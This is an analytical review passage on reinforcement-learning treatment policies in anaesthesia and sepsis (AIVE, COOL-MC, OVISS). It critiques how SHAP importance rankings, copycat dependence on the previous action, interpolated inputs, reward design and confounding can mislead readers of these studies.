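During most major operations a machine breathes for the patient. As the anaesthetic wears off, the anaesthetist decides when to turn the ventilator off and when to help with manual breaths, until the patient can breathe unaided. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control*, trained a reinforcement-learning model called AIVE to make this decision every second. They used 14,306 operations at a hospital in Seoul, where patients took just under eight minutes on average to emerge from anaesthesia. These operations provided 6.8 million one-second time points. They set aside 15% of the operations for testing and also tested AIVE on 406 operations at a second hospital.

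AIVE has two actions, ventilation on and ventilation off. Manual breaths count as on. Lee and colleagues describe the state as having 10 features, but their list contains 14:

- the concentrations of three anaesthetic drugs;
- peak airway pressure and the volume of each breath;
- airway pressure and exhaled carbon dioxide, both averaged over six seconds;
- heart rate, systolic blood pressure and oxygen saturation;
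- whether the patient has begun to breathe spontaneously;
- the accumulated time without breathing (apnoea) since the ventilator went off;
- whether the patient currently depends on ventilation, and whether the breathing tube is still in place.

The reward at each second is

$$r_t = \max\bigl(-20,\; -(v_{\text{apnoea}} + \alpha_1 v_{\text{oxygen}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{heart}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{systolic}} + \alpha_4 v_{\text{peak}})\bigr)$$

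Each *v* is a penalty for the patient's condition in the next second. AIVE loses reward for apnoea beyond six seconds, for an oxygen saturation below 97%, and for a heart rate, systolic pressure or peak airway pressure 20% above its starting value. The weights α reflect anaesthetists' judgement, and the total penalty for any second cannot exceed 20.

The researchers trained 300 versions of the policy with conservative Q-learning and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound under fitted Q-evaluation. That bound was 0.185, on a scale from −1 to 1, while the upper bound for the clinicians was −0.406. At the second hospital, the policy's lower bound was 0.506 and the clinicians' upper bound was 0.154. Fitted Q-evaluation is weak evidence by itself, because it also favoured the dexmedetomidine policy in Seoul, where importance sampling favoured the clinicians.

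Lee and colleagues also found that the longer the clinicians' ventilation differed from AIVE's, the longer the patient's oxygen, heart rate or blood pressure stayed outside set limits (a rank correlation of 0.25). Both durations were measured in seconds, and an emergence could last from 2 to 20 minutes. A slow emergence leaves more time for both disagreement and instability, so differences in emergence length could produce some of this correlation even if AIVE's advice were no better than the clinicians' practice.

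In the SHAP analysis, low airway pressure was the most important input for both the clinicians' policy and AIVE's. Lee and colleagues concluded that clinicians "usually focused only on the level of" airway pressure, while AIVE also used inputs such as apnoea time and spontaneous breathing.

They write that they applied SHAP to each policy "with 500 weak learners applied in the internal test dataset". A weak learner is a simple model, typically a small decision tree, that is accurate only when combined with many others. AIVE is a neural network, which has no weak learners, so the charts probably explain tree models fitted to AIVE's actions and to the clinicians' actions, as in the dexmedetomidine study. The article does not specify the type of model, the output it predicted or the reference patients, and it gives no fidelity figure.

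### Airway pressure as a record of the last action

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs, so airway pressure rises with each breath it delivers and falls between breaths. A six-second average smooths out most of this variation because each breath takes five or six seconds at 10 to 12 breaths a minute. The average therefore stays raised while the ventilator is running and drops within seconds of someone turning it off, so a model could use it almost as an on/off indicator.

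Anaesthetists do not reconsider ventilation every second. If an emergence lasts 469 seconds and the anaesthetist turns ventilation on or off six times, a model that repeats the previous second's action is right for 463 seconds, or 98.7% of the time. A clinician model could come close to this accuracy with airway pressure alone. Its SHAP chart would then have one long bar for airway pressure, even if the anaesthetists had been watching the chest move, feeling the resistance of the bag or waiting for the patient to open her eyes. AIVE's state includes none of these signs.

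If low pressure makes the model more likely to predict "off", the model is probably continuing the last action, but if low pressure makes "on" more likely, this looks more like a response to a patient who isn't getting enough air. A ranking by absolute size would not show this difference because it ignores the direction of the attributions.

Similarly, the two extra AIVE inputs that Lee and colleagues single out, apnoea time and spontaneous breathing, add less information than they seem to, because they partly restate ventilation status and airway pressure. Apnoea time rises above zero only after someone turns the ventilator off. The software infers spontaneous breathing from abrupt changes in airway pressure, such as a drop of at least 3 cmH₂O below the ventilator's set minimum.

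Apnoea time may still mark a real difference between AIVE and clinicians. The reward penalises apnoea, so training would favour responding to it, whereas an anaesthetist may tolerate a pause because rising carbon dioxide stimulates breathing. That difference in goals would not show that clinicians overlooked the apnoea.

The SHAP figure's legend defines an abbreviation for intubation but none for ventilation status. If the fitted models did not receive ventilation status, airway pressure would have been the obvious substitute for it. If they did, ventilation status and airway pressure are so closely related that how much importance SHAP assigned to each would depend on how it filled in unknown values.

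The published results support only the claim that airway pressure was the most useful input for a model predicting what clinicians did each second. They cannot show how much of its importance came from clinicians continuing their last action. To show this, Lee and colleagues would need to report how often clinicians changed the ventilation, how accurate a model is when given only the previous action, and how much the other 13 inputs improve that accuracy.

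### How well the last treatment predicts the next

Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for four other kinds of decision in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* They fitted several types of model to clinicians' choices and measured each model's AUROC, which reflects how well it distinguishes decisions where clinicians chose a treatment from those where they did not. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The ranges cover the different model types.

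| Decision | Current observations only | Previous treatment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid and vasopressor in sepsis | 78–84 | 88–91 | 91–95 |
| Treatment of severe lung disease in intensive care | 75–79 | 93–95 | 94–96 |
| Drug for rheumatoid arthritis | 59–62 | 95 | 96 |
| MRI scan for suspected Alzheimer's disease | 54–56 | 52–54 | 53–57 |

In rheumatoid arthritis, the previous drug predicts the next one almost perfectly, while 33 current observations are of little use in predicting it. Most patients stay on a drug for as long as it works, and the reasons for choosing it come from an earlier visit, so this pattern doesn't show that rheumatologists ignore their patients' joints. The scan is an exception in the table, probably because having one scan is not a strong reason to order another.

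The average also hides cases where the previous treatment is a weaker predictor. Matsson and colleagues grouped the sepsis patients by how quickly their NEWS2 score, a summary of vital signs, was changing. In the two groups with the fastest change, a model given only the previous treatment had an AUROC 9% to 11% lower than a model given the full history. The gap was about 7% in two groups with more stable scores. The previous treatment also predicted choices poorly early in the stay, when clinicians were first deciding on treatment.

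### A sepsis policy that relied on earlier fluid

Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, found a similar dependence in a learned policy and treated it as a possible fault. The policy acts in ICU-Sepsis, a sepsis simulation that other researchers built from the records of about 17,000 patients in MIMIC-III. The simulation groups patients' conditions into 716 clusters and, for each cluster and each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, includes the estimated probability of moving to every other cluster, to survival or to death.

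The tool COOL-MC calculates exact probabilities in such a model, so Gross did not need off-policy evaluation. The best possible policy has a survival rate of 87.51% and the worst 63.3%. These figures are exact for the simulation, but the simulation is an estimate from records more than a decade old.

Gross first trained a neural network to imitate the best policy and then continued with reinforcement learning, during which a "shield" replaced any suboptimal choice with a randomly selected optimal one. The network takes 47 inputs, the average measurements of the patients in the current cluster. The finished policy reached a survival rate of 87.51%, which left no room for improvement on that measure.

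Gross then examined the policy with two importance methods, neither of which is SHAP:

- Feature pruning sets all of the network's connections from one input to zero and recalculates the survival rate. The drop is the input's importance.
- Permutation ranking leaves the network intact. It replaces one input's value with values from other states and records how much the chosen treatment changes.

Pruning tests the outcome when the policy lacks an input at every decision, while permutation tests the policy's behaviour in one state. Unlike SHAP, both methods alter one input at a time, so if two inputs carry the same information, pruning either one may have little effect and both can look unimportant.

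Pruning the total fluid given in the previous four hours lowered survival more than pruning any other input, and permutation ranked this input first in 93.4% of states. Gross suggests that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose without really responding to the patient's organ function. That can work in a simulation where dose and condition are correlated, but it could fail where they are not, for instance if a patient arrives from another hospital without a record of the fluid given there.

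The earlier fluid dose could have a high importance score even if the policy rarely repeats it. The network has to identify which of 716 clusters the patient is in, and the earlier dose may help tell them apart, even where the policy then recommends a very different dose. Fluid in millilitres also covers a much wider numerical range than blood pH, so it could dominate the network if the inputs were on their original scales. A table comparing previous and recommended fluid levels for the 716 clusters would show how often the policy repeats the previous level.

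The simulation is also a weak test of repetition. The network's "previous dose" input is the average for patients in the cluster, so it may differ from the dose the policy has just recommended. At a bedside, the input would be the dose the patient actually received.

### A policy that only repeats

Robotics researchers call this risk the copycat problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a car waiting at a red light. A program that copies the driver's previous action matches the driver at every moment except when the light turns green. When the program drives the car itself, its previous action at the light was to brake, so it keeps braking and never moves off.

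The same thing can happen with a vasopressor. Suppose a patient stays for 12 intervals. Her blood pressure is normal for the first six and then falls, and the clinicians give the drug from interval 7 to the end.

| | Intervals 1–6 | Interval 7 | Intervals 8–12 | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | None | Drug | Drug | |
| Policy repeats the recorded dose | None | None | Drug | 11 of 12 |
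| Policy repeats its own dose | None | None | None | 6 of 12 |

In the second row, the previous dose comes from the clinicians, as it usually would when researchers measure agreement with past records. The policy is wrong only once, when the patient changes, because the clinicians' decision at interval 7 corrects its input for interval 8. In the third row, nobody corrects the input, and the patient never gets the drug. In both rows, SHAP would give all the credit to the previous dose and none to blood pressure.

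Wen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in six simulated robots that learned by imitating an expert. They tried to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine actions alone. The learned policies were more predictable than the expert in all six cases, and those that exceeded the expert by the most tended to earn the lowest rewards. In one task, some robots never started moving.

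Reinforcement learning is somewhat less prone to copying recorded actions because it also learns from rewards. However, AIVE and the dexmedetomidine policy both used conservative Q-learning, which favours the recorded actions. The clinician models in the SHAP comparisons lack this protection because they are fitted only to predict the recorded action.

### Filled-in values and the decision to order a test

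Laboratory values can also reflect clinicians' decisions. A hospital may measure creatinine once a day, while a policy needs a value every hour or every four hours. Researchers often carry the last result forward until the next one arrives, as *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* did for sepsis. A waterfall plot for a 10 p.m. decision may then include a bar for a 6 a.m. creatinine result without showing when it was measured. The bar correctly describes what the policy used, but a clinician might think the policy was responding to the patient's current kidney function.

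Interpolation is also a problem because it uses measurements taken after the decision. In the AIVE data, the ventilator recorded some variables only about once every seven seconds, and Lee and colleagues filled the gaps by linear interpolation, followed by forward and backward filling. Suppose the breath volume is 0 ml in one reading and 490 ml seven seconds later, because the anaesthetist began to ventilate at second 4. Interpolation puts 210 ml at second 3, before anyone had delivered a breath. A clinician model could use that value to predict the decision to ventilate, and SHAP would rank breath volume as important. A live system would not have the value at second 3, because the later reading would not yet exist.

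*Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* describes a precaution against a related error. When a clinician gave a treatment partway through an hour, the researchers ended the interval there and moved later measurements to the next one. Otherwise, a blood pressure that the vasopressor had already raised could have appeared among the reasons for giving it. The researchers note that reinforcement-learning studies rarely take this step.

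The choice to order a test can also predict treatment, whatever the result. Suppose clinicians suspect that 20 of 100 patients are deteriorating. They measure lactate in those 20 and treat 12 of them, based on how the patients look and not on the lactate result. They treat 4 of the 80 untested patients. The software fills in a standard lactate of 1.5 for all 80.

A flexible model that receives only lactate could learn to output 0.05 when the value is exactly 1.5 and 0.60 otherwise. The average output is 0.16, so every tested patient has an attribution of +0.44 for lactate. A reader would naturally conclude that clinicians treat because lactate is high, although the result played no part. A beeswarm plot could reveal the pattern, because results below 1.5 would have the same positive attribution as results above it. If another hospital measured lactate in everyone, the model would predict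 treatment for 60% of patients there.

Researchers can add inputs for whether a test was done and how long ago. These inputs make the policy's dependence on clinicians' testing decisions visible, but they don't remove it. A policy that relies on a recent lactate order still depends on a clinician's suspicion, and it may be of little help before any clinician is suspicious.

### Checking decisions where treatment changed

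Researchers can look past continuation by concentrating on the decisions where clinicians changed the treatment. Matsson and colleagues did this for rheumatoid arthritis. They trained their models on all visits but measured accuracy at the visits where patients switched drugs. A decision tree needed about 30 leaves (end points) to predict these switches nearly as well as possible, so the rule for changing a drug was far more complicated than "continue", which covers most visits.

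When there are only two actions, fitting a new model only to cases where treatment changed would be a mistake. In those cases, every patient off the drug starts it and every patient on it stops, so the previous action predicts the new one perfectly and its attribution would grow even larger. It is safer to group patients by their previous treatment and include those whose treatment stayed the same.

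Consider 100 intervals of care, with these decisions about a vasopressor:

| Previous interval | Lactate | Intervals | Drug given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | Normal | 50 | 0 |
| No drug | High | 10 | 2 |
| Drug | Normal | 10 | 8 |
| Drug | High | 30 | 30 |

Repeating the previous action correctly predicts the clinician's choice in 96 of the 100 intervals. The four exceptions are all consistent with the patient's lactate, as both starts were in patients with a high value and both stops in patients with a normal one. If a clinician model outputs the observed proportion treated for each combination of previous action and lactate (0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1), the global importance is 0.38 for the previous action and 0.10 for lactate. These values use marginal replacement, with all 100 intervals as the reference.

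A second chart uses only the 60 intervals without the drug beforehand, both as the decisions to explain and as the reference. The previous action is the same in all of them, so it receives 0. Lactate is the only input with any credit, at +0.17 for a patient with a high value. The model is the same, but this chart shows what distinguishes patients who start the drug from those who do not, which a clinician is more likely to want to know. For AIVE, the equivalent would be one chart for seconds when ventilation was on and another for seconds when it was off.

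Another check is to remove the treatment history and retrain the policy. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* reports this test on a sepsis policy whose state had included cumulative fluid and vasopressor doses. Without those inputs, the average recommended dose rose 1.6- to 1.8-fold for vasopressor and 1.7- to 3.1-fold for fluid. The new policy recommended some vasopressor at every time point.

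The researchers' explanation is that too much treatment does cumulative harm, such as fluid building up in the lungs. Patients who have already received a lot of treatment tend to do worse, and clinicians are less likely to give them more. A policy trained without past doses may attribute the better outcomes of patients who had received less to further treatment. Retraining a policy without the dose history tests how much it depends on that history, but the new policy may therefore be more dangerous than the original. Wen and colleagues likewise caution against removing all information about the previous action, because some of it is needed to choose the next one.

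Research on self-driving cars offers a less drastic alternative. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes how Bansal and colleagues hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples, which forced the network to use other cues as well. Researchers could likewise hide past doses in some of the records used to train a sepsis policy, although given the results above, they would need to check that the policy did not start overtreating.

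Researchers also have to remove every input that contains the same information. If they deleted ventilation status from AIVE but left airway pressure, breath volume and apnoea time, a retrained model could reconstruct the missing input almost perfectly, and the test would make ventilation status look unimportant.

The clinician model used for importance sampling should keep the treatment history. Matsson and colleagues found that models with only a coarse record of past treatment gave lower probabilities to the drugs that clinicians actually chose. The products of inverse probabilities used to compute the weights then grew much faster over a course of treatment, which makes the estimates less stable. A single study may therefore need both a clinician model with the full history for evaluation and separate charts of starts and stops for explanation.

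## Starting vasopressin in septic shock: important inputs are not a treatment rule

The policy in the OVISS study covers only when to start vasopressin, unlike the ventilation and sepsis policies. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained the policy on hospital records and used SHAP to rank its inputs at the times it recommended starting the drug.

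Vasopressin is a hormone that constricts blood vessels. In septic shock, when sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure, clinicians first give norepinephrine, and guidelines suggest adding vasopressin if the pressure stays too low. The guidelines don't define an evidence-based norepinephrine dose at which to add it, but some clinicians do so at 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Norepinephrine doses below are in this unit unless stated otherwise.

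### An hourly decision to start or wait

Kalimouttou and colleagues developed the policy using records from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. They evaluated it on another 628 patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 other US hospitals. All the patients were already on norepinephrine. The records began an hour after the onset of shock and ran for up to 120 hours. Every hour, the policy uses baseline characteristics and 14 hourly inputs to choose whether to start vasopressin or wait. It does not choose a dose or decide when to stop vasopressin.

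The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal on a critical-care review website, lists the rewards:

- −20 for death, in the last recorded hour;
- +1 for each hour survived;
- +3 if the SOFA score falls over the next six hours;
- +1 if lactate falls over the next six hours;
- +1 if mean arterial pressure recovers from below 65 mmHg within four hours;
- +1 if the norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours.

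The learning method, fitted Q-iteration, repeatedly refits a model of Q-values to the records, here with a discount factor of 0.99. The Bottom Line objects that the method, unlike conservative Q-learning, had no penalty for choosing treatments that clinicians never gave in a similar state.

In the external datasets, the policy and the clinicians started vasopressin in these circumstances (medians, with the middle half of patients in brackets):

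| | Clinicians | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 3,186 (31%) | 8,884 (87%) |
| Norepinephrine dose | 0.37 (0.17–0.69) | 0.20 (0.08–0.45) |
| Hours since shock onset | 5 (1–14) | 4 (1–8) |
| SOFA score | 9 (6–12) | 7 (5–10) |
| Lactate, mmol/l | 3.6 (1.8–6.8) | 2.5 (1.7–4.9) |

Weighted importance sampling estimated the policy's expected reward to be 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 internal patients, the difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129). The main article does not give an effective sample size or, as The Bottom Line notes, the accuracy of the clinician model.

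The result that drew most attention came from a regression comparing hours when clinicians did what the policy recommended with hours when they did not. After adjustment, agreement was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91) and kidney replacement therapy (0.47), but there was no difference in the odds of mechanical ventilation (1.00). Of the 2,362 patients for whom the policy recommended vasopressin and clinicians also gave it, only 338 (14%) received it in the recommended hour.

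### SHAP at the moment of starting

The four most important inputs when the policy recommended starting vasopressin were time since shock onset, SOFA score, norepinephrine dose and lactate. The method is in the supplement, and the main text does not state which output the SHAP values explain or which reference patients they use.

The output being explained and the choice of reference patients both matter here, particularly for the top-ranked input, time since onset. If the SHAP values explain a Q-value, time since onset could rank first just because the records stop at 120 hours. With or without vasopressin, a patient who survives has about 70 discounted points for survival still to come at the onset of shock but only 18 at hour 100. If the SHAP values instead explain the yes-or-no recommendation, and the reference patients are also at the moment of starting vasopressin, the average output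 is already 1 and each patient's attributions must add up to 0.

Analysing only starts also hides the inputs that stop the policy from giving the drug. Take an invented policy that starts vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose is high, unless clinicians suspect gut ischaemia (too little blood flow to the bowel), which vasopressin can worsen. The dose is high in half of all hours, and clinicians suspect ischaemia in a tenth of hours, whatever the dose. With all hours as the reference and marginal replacement, the attributions are:

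| Hours explained | Norepinephrine dose | Suspected ischaemia (yes or no) |
|---|---|---|
| High dose, no ischaemia: policy starts | +0.475 | +0.075 |
| High dose, ischaemia: policy waits | +0.225 | −0.675 |

In a chart of vasopressin starts, ischaemia has less than a sixth of the dose's importance. A clinician might conclude that ischaemia has little effect on the policy's decisions, but it overrides the dose every time.

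The OVISS policy never recommended vasopressin for 1,333 of the external patients, so a chart of its recommended starts omits them. These patients may be unusual. If all 2,362 patients for whom the policy recommended vasopressin and clinicians gave it were from the external datasets, then clinicians gave it to 824 (62%) of the 1,333, but to only 27% of the patients for whom the policy recommended it. Perhaps the policy did not recommend the drug for some of the sickest patients, or clinicians started it before the policy would have. SHAP values for the hours when the policy did not recommend vasopressin would help distinguish these explanations.

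### The same bar for opposite rules

Rankings leave out thresholds as well as signs. Suppose that norepinephrine doses of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 are equally common, and that three policies use nothing but the dose:

| Policy starts vasopressin if the dose is | Share of hours with a start | Global importance of the dose, all hours | Attribution at each start |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0.1 | 80% | 0.32 | +0.20 |
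| at least 0.4 | 20% | 0.32 | +0.80 |
| below 0.4 | 80% | 0.32 | +0.20 |

All three policies have the same bar in a chart of global importance. The first and last have the same attribution at every start, even though they respond to the dose in opposite directions. The policy with the higher threshold has a larger attribution at starts only because it starts vasopressin less often.

The OVISS ranking also leaves out interactions. Two of its leading inputs, the SOFA score and the norepinephrine dose, overlap because the standard SOFA score adds a point when the dose exceeds 0.1 µg/kg/min. Some of the importance assigned to the SOFA score may therefore reflect the dose.

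The medians in the first table are not thresholds for starting vasopressin. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a review, cites the policy's median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 as evidence that vasopressin may be useful at lower norepinephrine doses than guidelines recommend. But half of the policy's starts were at doses below 0.20, and a quarter were above 0.45. The same policy's median also varied between datasets, from 0.16 in MIMIC-IV to 0.35 in eICU. Nor does a median show that the policy used the dose to decide, because a policy that started vasopressin in everyone at hour 4 would also have a median dose.

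The two medians also describe different groups of patients. Suppose clinicians start vasopressin in three patients, at norepinephrine doses of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. A policy starts it at the same doses in these three, and at 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 in five milder patients. The median falls from 0.4 to 0.2, although none of the clinicians' three patients gets the drug earlier. The OVISS policy treated almost three times as many patients as the clinicians did, so this could explain some of the difference in its table. In MIMIC-IV, the policy's median start was an hour later than the clinicians'.

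### Simple rules built from the same inputs

Kalimouttou and colleagues also tested three simple rules for starting vasopressin:

- lactate above 4 mmol/l;
- a norepinephrine dose above 0.7;
- mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg more than 12 hours after the onset of shock.

Each rule did significantly worse than the clinicians' observed care in the study's mortality regression. Together, the rules use three of the four top-ranked inputs, so knowing which inputs matter was not enough to write a good rule.

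A good rule could still be simple. All three cut-offs are later or higher than the clinicians' own medians (a lactate of 3.6 mmol/l, a dose of 0.37 and 5 hours). Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) call the rules clinically irrelevant in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to appraising clinical AI studies that uses OVISS as its example. They suggest a lactate above 2, a dose above 0.25 or 6 hours from onset as fairer comparisons. A policy that treats 87% of patients might be little better than one of these simple rules.

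*Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) is a later, small study of a rule close to one of them. It covers 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 and withhold it below that. Mortality was 30.6% when clinicians followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. The adjusted odds ratio for death when they departed from it was 2.27 (1.08 to 4.85).

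More than half of the OVISS policy's recommended starts were at doses where this protocol says to wait. Yet agreement with either the policy or the protocol was associated with lower mortality. Different patients may benefit from each. Well-run care may also be more likely to match any sensible rule, and patients who are doing badly may be more likely to receive unusual treatment. De Nadal lists confounding and time-dependent bias among the possible explanations and does not claim that agreement lowered mortality.

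### Changing the advice, changing the benefit, saving lives

SHAP addresses whether an input, such as the norepinephrine dose, changed the policy's recommendation. It does not address whether the input changes how much vasopressin helps or whether the policy saves lives by responding to it, although a reader could draw both conclusions from the SHAP ranking and the odds ratio together.

A learned policy can respond to an input that has no influence on the drug's benefit. Suppose lactate peaks and then falls on its own, and clinicians tend to start vasopressin near the peak. In the records, starting vasopressin at a high lactate would be followed by improvement, so a policy could learn to start the drug when lactate is high even if vasopressin had no effect on lactate. SHAP values would correctly show that high lactate raised the policy's probability of starting vasopressin.

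To tell whether the norepinephrine dose changes the benefit of vasopressin, we need to compare patients treated with and without vasopressin at different doses. The randomised trial VASST, which assigned 778 patients to norepinephrine with or without vasopressin, allows this comparison. It found no overall reduction in mortality. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that among patients on less than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine per minute, 28-day mortality was 26.5% with vasopressin and 35.7% without (p = 0.05). For a 75 kg patient, that limit is 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite this subgroup to support the policy. But the test of whether the effect differed between mild and severe shock gave a p-value of 0.10, which is weak evidence that the dose changes the benefit.

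*The Eight Unanswered and Answered Questions about the Use of Vasopressors* describes an observational study in which the odds of death rose by 20.7% for every 10 micrograms per minute of norepinephrine patients were receiving when vasopressin began, up to 60 micrograms per minute. This is consistent with a benefit from starting early, but the same pattern would appear if vasopressin did nothing, because sicker patients need more norepinephrine. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, favors the second explanation based on similar data, and identifies severity at initiation, rather than exact timing, as the key determinant of survival. The norepinephrine dose is certainly a prognostic factor, but only possibly an effect modifier.

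The claim that the policy saves lives rests on the odds ratio of 0.81, and Kalimouttou and colleagues checked how easily confounding could explain it. They calculated an E-value, the strength that an unmeasured confounder would need to account for the whole association. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

Death was common here, so the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. For the odds ratio of 0.81, the square root is 0.90 and its inverse is 1.11, which gives an E of 1.46. The upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives an E of 1.27.

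A factor that made agreement 1.46 times as likely and reduced the risk of death by the same ratio could explain the entire association. A factor with ratios of 1.27 could make the association statistically non-significant. The article describes the confounder as raising both agreement and mortality, which would hide a benefit rather than create a false one. Prompt control of the source of infection might raise agreement and lower mortality, but the records did not contain it.

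Another check used an outcome that vasopressin should not affect, death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, and found no significant association (odds ratio 1.17, 0.94 to 1.44). This check could reveal an error in the analysis, but it is a poor test for confounding, because a confounder such as an untreated abscess would not make death more likely in odd hours than in even ones. The third check replaced the policy with a fixed start two hours after the onset of shock, which Kalimouttou and colleagues chose as an exposure that should show no effect. The odds ratio was 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). Someone who took "start earlier" as the lesson of the study would do roughly the same thing, and it was not associated with lower mortality.

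Adding hospital and unit characteristics changed the estimate for the Pittsburgh patients to 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01). Among patients for whom the policy advised against vasopressin throughout, the findings were neutral, so there is little evidence that the policy can identify patients who are better off without the drug.

Kalimouttou and colleagues offer several reasons why the policy might still work. Patients in septic shock are often short of vasopressin, and replacing it lets clinicians give less norepinephrine, which may limit harm to the heart. Vasopressin may also raise the filtration pressure in the kidneys, which would fit the lower use of kidney replacement therapy. They argue that trials with three or four arms cannot cover every way to use these drugs, and that the policy may use the available data differently from clinicians. They also suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign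 of greater vigilance and closer monitoring. If so, some of the benefit came from that care rather than from the drug. They acknowledge that confounding may have obscured the true effects and call for randomised trials before anyone uses the policy at the bedside.

### Points for reducing norepinephrine

The policy may rely on the SOFA score and norepinephrine partly because of how the reward is defined. Vasopressin allows clinicians to reduce norepinephrine, which directly raises the reward. Reducing norepinephrine can also raise the reward a second time by lowering the SOFA score, which includes norepinephrine but, in its standard form, not vasopressin.

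Suppose the policy starts vasopressin at hour 4, and by hour 10 the patient needs a norepinephrine dose of 0.10 instead of 0.12, which lowers the SOFA score by one point. If the software checks every hour whether the score is lower six hours later, this single fall earns 3 points in each of hours 4 to 9, or 18 in total. The lower norepinephrine dose earns another 4 points because its window is four hours. The total of 22, before discounting, exceeds the 20-point penalty for a death, although no organ has recovered.

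Murray and colleagues raise the general concern that repeated small rewards may outweigh the penalty for death. The Bottom Line calls the weights arbitrary and points out that rewards for several future hours count some improvements twice. It gives the example of a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours and one who dies there after 44. If only survival and death are counted, both patients score 24. With the discount of 0.99, the patient who dies scores about one point higher.

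Different reward weights can also change which input SHAP ranks first, even when the patients and the drug's effects stay the same. Suppose vasopressin makes a reduction in norepinephrine 50 percentage points more likely if the norepinephrine dose is high, makes a fall in lactate 20 points more likely if lactate is high, and has side effects that subtract 0.3 reward points. If each improvement adds 1 point, starting vasopressin is worthwhile only when the norepinephrine dose is high, and SHAP attributes the decision entirely to that dose. If a lower dose adds 0.5 points and lower lactate adds 2, starting is worthwhile only when lactate is high, and SHAP attributes the decision entirely to lactate.

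When Kalimouttou and colleagues weighted the reward components equally, or when they used two-hour steps, agreement with the resulting policy was no longer significantly associated with mortality. The main article gives a SHAP ranking only for the original policy, so it does not show whether the same four inputs would rank highest under these alternatives. Murray and colleagues note that equal weights make death count for even less, and they propose limiting the smaller rewards so that their total cannot exceed the penalty for death.

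With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). Murray and colleagues consider all the tested values, from 0.90 to 0.99, heavily weighted towards the long term and suggest trying 0.5 to 0.7. Their view seems doubtful with hourly steps, because a reward 24 hours away keeps 79% of its value at 0.99, 29% at 0.95 and 8% at 0.90. At the lower tested values, the policy is therefore already optimized mostly for improvement within the day.

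Murray and colleagues also criticise the limited state, which describes the current hour without trends. A lactate of 3 is the same input whether it has fallen from 6 or risen from 1, so two patients whose other inputs match get the same advice and the same SHAP plot. Adding the trend might change the policy, and it would certainly add another input among which SHAP divides the attribution.

### A randomised trial of earlier vasopressin

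*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a commentary from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, called the OVISS study outstanding and took it as further support for earlier, individualised use of vasopressin. The headline of CHEST Physician's article, *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, presents an association as causal, but in the article the intensivist Natalie Achamallah said that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

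By then a trial of earlier vasopressin was already under way. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated monthly between two strategies, with the first chosen at random. One strategy recommended vasopressin once other vasopressors reached the equivalent of a norepinephrine dose of 0.1, and the other recommended it at 0.4. Clinicians could depart from either strategy.

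The results came out in October 2026. According to HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026), 28-day mortality among the trial's 3,959 patients was 31.8% with the lower threshold and 33.0% with the higher one. The strategies changed practice. Among the patients whose care they were most likely to affect, 68.0% received vasopressin under the lower threshold and 42.7% under the higher one. The median peak dose of other vasopressors before vasopressin was 0.14 in the lower-threshold group and 0.34 in the higher-threshold group. Europa Press' *Sepsis* adds that cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with the lower threshold.

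If the two groups were about equal in size, the crude odds ratio for death is 0.95, with an interval of roughly 0.83 to 1.08 before adjusting for clustering by hospital. An odds ratio of 0.81 would have lowered mortality from 33.0% to about 28.5%. The two odds ratios are only loosely comparable, because many patients in both groups received the same treatment and OVISS measured hourly agreement with a policy, not assignment to a threshold. Still, the trial suggests that a large benefit from earlier vasopressin in general is unlikely.

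The trial did not test the OVISS policy, which might still select the right patients at either threshold. Testing this would require randomising patients or hospitals to receive the policy's recommendations or usual care. Peltan and colleagues planned to examine whether the effect of the lower threshold varies with age, the source of infection or the non-cardiovascular part of the SOFA score. This can show whether an input changes the benefit of earlier vasopressin, although these comparisons are exploratory under the protocol.

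## Glucocorticoids in sepsis: similar rankings, different decisions

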